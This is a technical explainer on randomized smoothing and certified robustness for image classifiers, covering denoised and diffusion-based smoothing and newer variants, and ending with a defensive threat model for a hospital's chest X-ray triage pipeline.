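Write F(x) for the label that the pipeline gives to x, from preprocessing to head. The smoothed system makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy, runs F on all of them, and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability that F gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the picture with a Euclidean length below

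R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the smoothed system's answer. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

If σ = 0.25, and 97.7% of noisy copies get the label "permitted" and 2.3% get "prohibited", the radius R is 0.125 × (2 − (−2)) = 0.5, because Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.023) is about −2. With σ = 0.5, only 84.1% of the copies would need the label "permitted" to give the same radius, but the noisier copies are harder to classify.

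The proof works because an attacker who moves the picture by δ only moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so F can't treat them very differently. In the worst case, F has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the share of the leading label falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖ / σ).

In the example, a change of length 0.25 can lower the share from 97.7% to 84.1%, and one of length 0.5 can lower it to 50%, a tie. No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about F, because some pipeline with the same vote shares would change its answer just beyond R.

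F can be any function, even a random one, so the pipeline can include rounding, attention layers and unknown code. The formula is also exact for linear pipelines. For the small two-input pipeline with a margin of 2, smoothing certifies the full 0.71, apart from sampling error, while the product of Lipschitz constants certifies only 0.24.

Sampling error matters because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues run F on many noisy copies and use a lower confidence limit for p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. Even if 10,000 copies all get the same label, this limit is 99.93%, so the radius can't exceed about 3.2σ, or 0.8 when σ = 0.25.

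Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds. Returning an answer without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system gives no answer when the vote is too close. This happened for 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

### Putting a denoiser in front

Ordinary classifiers do badly in such a vote because they haven't learned to classify noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, but a company that rents someone else's classifier can't do that. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a denoiser between the added noise and the unchanged classifier. The certificate still holds because the denoiser is part of F.

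"Denoised Smoothing: A Provable Defense for Pretrained Classifiers" trained a denoiser so that the classifier gave a denoised copy of a picture the same label as the original. When the classifier could only be queried, the denoiser was trained on other classifiers and still worked. This version protected image services from Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai. A customer can therefore add the defence without the provider's help, but has to pay for a query for every noisy copy.

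Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, got much better results from a public diffusion model and a public classifier, without training either. The table shows ImageNet results in percent. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the system classifies correctly with a radius of at least 0.5.

| System | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy at 0.5 |
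|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 12 | 4 |
| Trained denoiser, query access only | 56 | 31 |
| Trained denoiser, full access | 60 | 33 |
| Classifier trained on noisy pictures | 67 | 49 |
| Public diffusion model and public classifier | 82.8 | 71.1 |

Part of the last improvement comes from the classifier, which was much stronger than the ones above it and scored 88.6% with no noise. The advantage also shrinks at larger radii. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy was 13.1%, below that of several earlier systems built specifically for noisy images.

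The denoiser also disturbs the classifier. If it estimates the noise imperfectly, the classifier receives

x + σ · (true noise − estimated noise),

where both noises are on a scale with standard deviation 1. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, showed that the gap between original and denoised pictures grows with σ. They trained the classifier on the noise that misled it most and reported higher certified accuracy on three datasets. Even plain fine-tuning on denoised pictures helps. With one CIFAR-10 classifier, it raised Carlini and colleagues' certified accuracy at 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%.

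Carlini and colleagues found that removing noise over many steps, with a little fresh noise added at each, produced sharper pictures with invented details, and that classifiers did better on the blurry pictures produced by a single step. Classifiers did better still with a multi-step method that added no fresh noise, so the number of steps was probably not the problem.

### Newer smoothing methods

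A single noise level has to suit every picture, and raising it gives larger certified radii but fewer correct answers. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed model to choose the level for each picture. The paper proves that the certificate remains valid if the chosen level stays the same throughout the certified region. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and the chance of a false certificate is at most the sum of the two models' chances. The table compares the method's certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, with that of Multiscale, an earlier method that also varies the noise.

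| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The improvements of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% in the abstract are relative to Multiscale. A fixed σ of 0.5 beats dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5, without fine-tuning the classifier. Dual smoothing is mainly useful to someone who wants one system to give reasonable accuracy at small radii and some certificates at radius 2.0.

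Other recent work tries to reduce the computation smoothing needs or make its denoiser more flexible. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that uses a locally linear approximation of the model. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and nearly ten times the certification speed. The approximation needs the model's derivatives, so the method wouldn't suit a customer who can only query the model. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends certificates to denoisers that take many steps and adapt each step to the image.

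### Attacks outside the certificate

A radius of 0.5 allows only a small change to an image. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by a third of a brightness level already uses up the radius. The usual PGD budget of 8 levels allows a change of length 12.2, about 24 times the radius. A certificate at 0.5 therefore gives very little assurance against ordinary PGD attacks, and none against stickers, rotations or most image-scaling attacks.

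The certificate also applies only from the point where the system adds the noise. If the marketplace adds noise after resizing, the certificate covers only changes to the small picture that stay within the radius. A scaling attack can exceed that radius because it can replace the small picture completely.

The guarantee covers only attacks made through the picture. Someone who overwrites h or the output can ignore the vote. A backdoored encoder can also receive valid certificates. If the picture contains a visible trigger, the noisy copies may consistently receive the attacker's label, which is then certified with a large radius. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies smoothing to the training process to cover changed training labels, but a company would have to obtain that guarantee separately.

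### A threat model for a hospital

Suppose a hospital sorts chest X-rays into "urgent" and "routine" to decide which ones radiologists read first. The radiologists eventually read them all. Some of the scans come from outside clinics. The hospital sends each scan to a hosted service, which resizes it, runs a public encoder and returns 768 numbers. A private linear head on the hospital's own computer turns these numbers into a label.

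The most plausible attacker at the input, though not at other stages, is a clinic that wants its own patients' scans read sooner. It knows the encoder exactly, can estimate the head from public X-rays, and learns roughly how each scan was labelled from how quickly the result comes back. It can change a scan only in ways that a radiologist won't notice.

| Stage | Plausible attacker | Test to run | Defence to fund first |
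|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | A clinic that wants its patients read sooner | PGD through the whole pipeline, and a centroid attack without the head | A record, for each clinic, of "urgent" scans that radiologists found routine |
| Preprocessing | The same clinic | A scaling attack on the exact resizing code | Area scaling on the hospital's own computers |
| Encoder weights | Someone who republishes the encoder with a backdoor or hostile code | Open the file in isolation and compare it with the laboratory's release | Signature checks and a weights-only format |
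| Representation | An employee of the hosting company, or an intruder there | Forge some representations and see whether anyone notices | Recomputing a random 1% in the hospital |
| Head's training data | A labelling contractor | Switch some labels in a copy of the data and see whether the checks find them | A second radiologist's label for a random sample |
| Head's weights | A hospital employee, or an intruder | Edit a copy of the head to accept one chosen scan, then run the usual checks | A signature whose key the head's editors don't hold |
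| Output | An extortionist inside the hospital's network | Switch labels in a test copy of the queue | A limit on how long any scan can wait |

The limit on waiting should come first overall. It caps the delay from a false "routine" label wherever in the pipeline the error arose, even if the cause was a backdoor in the laboratory's own release, which none of the file checks would find. The limit has to run separately from the queue software, or the extortionist could switch it off too. It doesn't stop the clinic from causing false "urgent" labels, which push other patients back. However, the record of radiologists' findings would expose a clinic that did this often, whatever technique it used.

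Recomputing 1% of representations also reveals whether the host has swapped the encoder, but it offers little protection against an attack on one patient, because a single forged scan would escape detection 99 times in 100.

The hospital should give the tester the real head for the PGD test. The difference between that result and the centroid attack's shows how much keeping the head secret protects the system. The tester should then remove each defence in turn and design a new attack each time. If accuracy under attack stays at 60% with or without a filter, the filter isn't helping against that attack, and the hospital can spend the money elsewhere.

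Smoothing would be a low priority in the budget. Running 100 noisy copies of each scan multiplies the encoder's work by 100, and certifying a radius takes thousands of copies. The noise that masks an attack can also hide a small tumour, and a diffusion model trained on everyday photographs might erase the tumour or add a false one. The hospital would have to measure accuracy on scans with small findings before considering a certificate.

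It would also have to decide what to do with scans when the vote is too close to call. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force a close vote with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. If these scans went to the front of the queue as a precaution, the clinic could get its patient read first without changing the certified answer. Leaving them in their normal place removes that incentive, but some urgent patients would then wait up to the limit.
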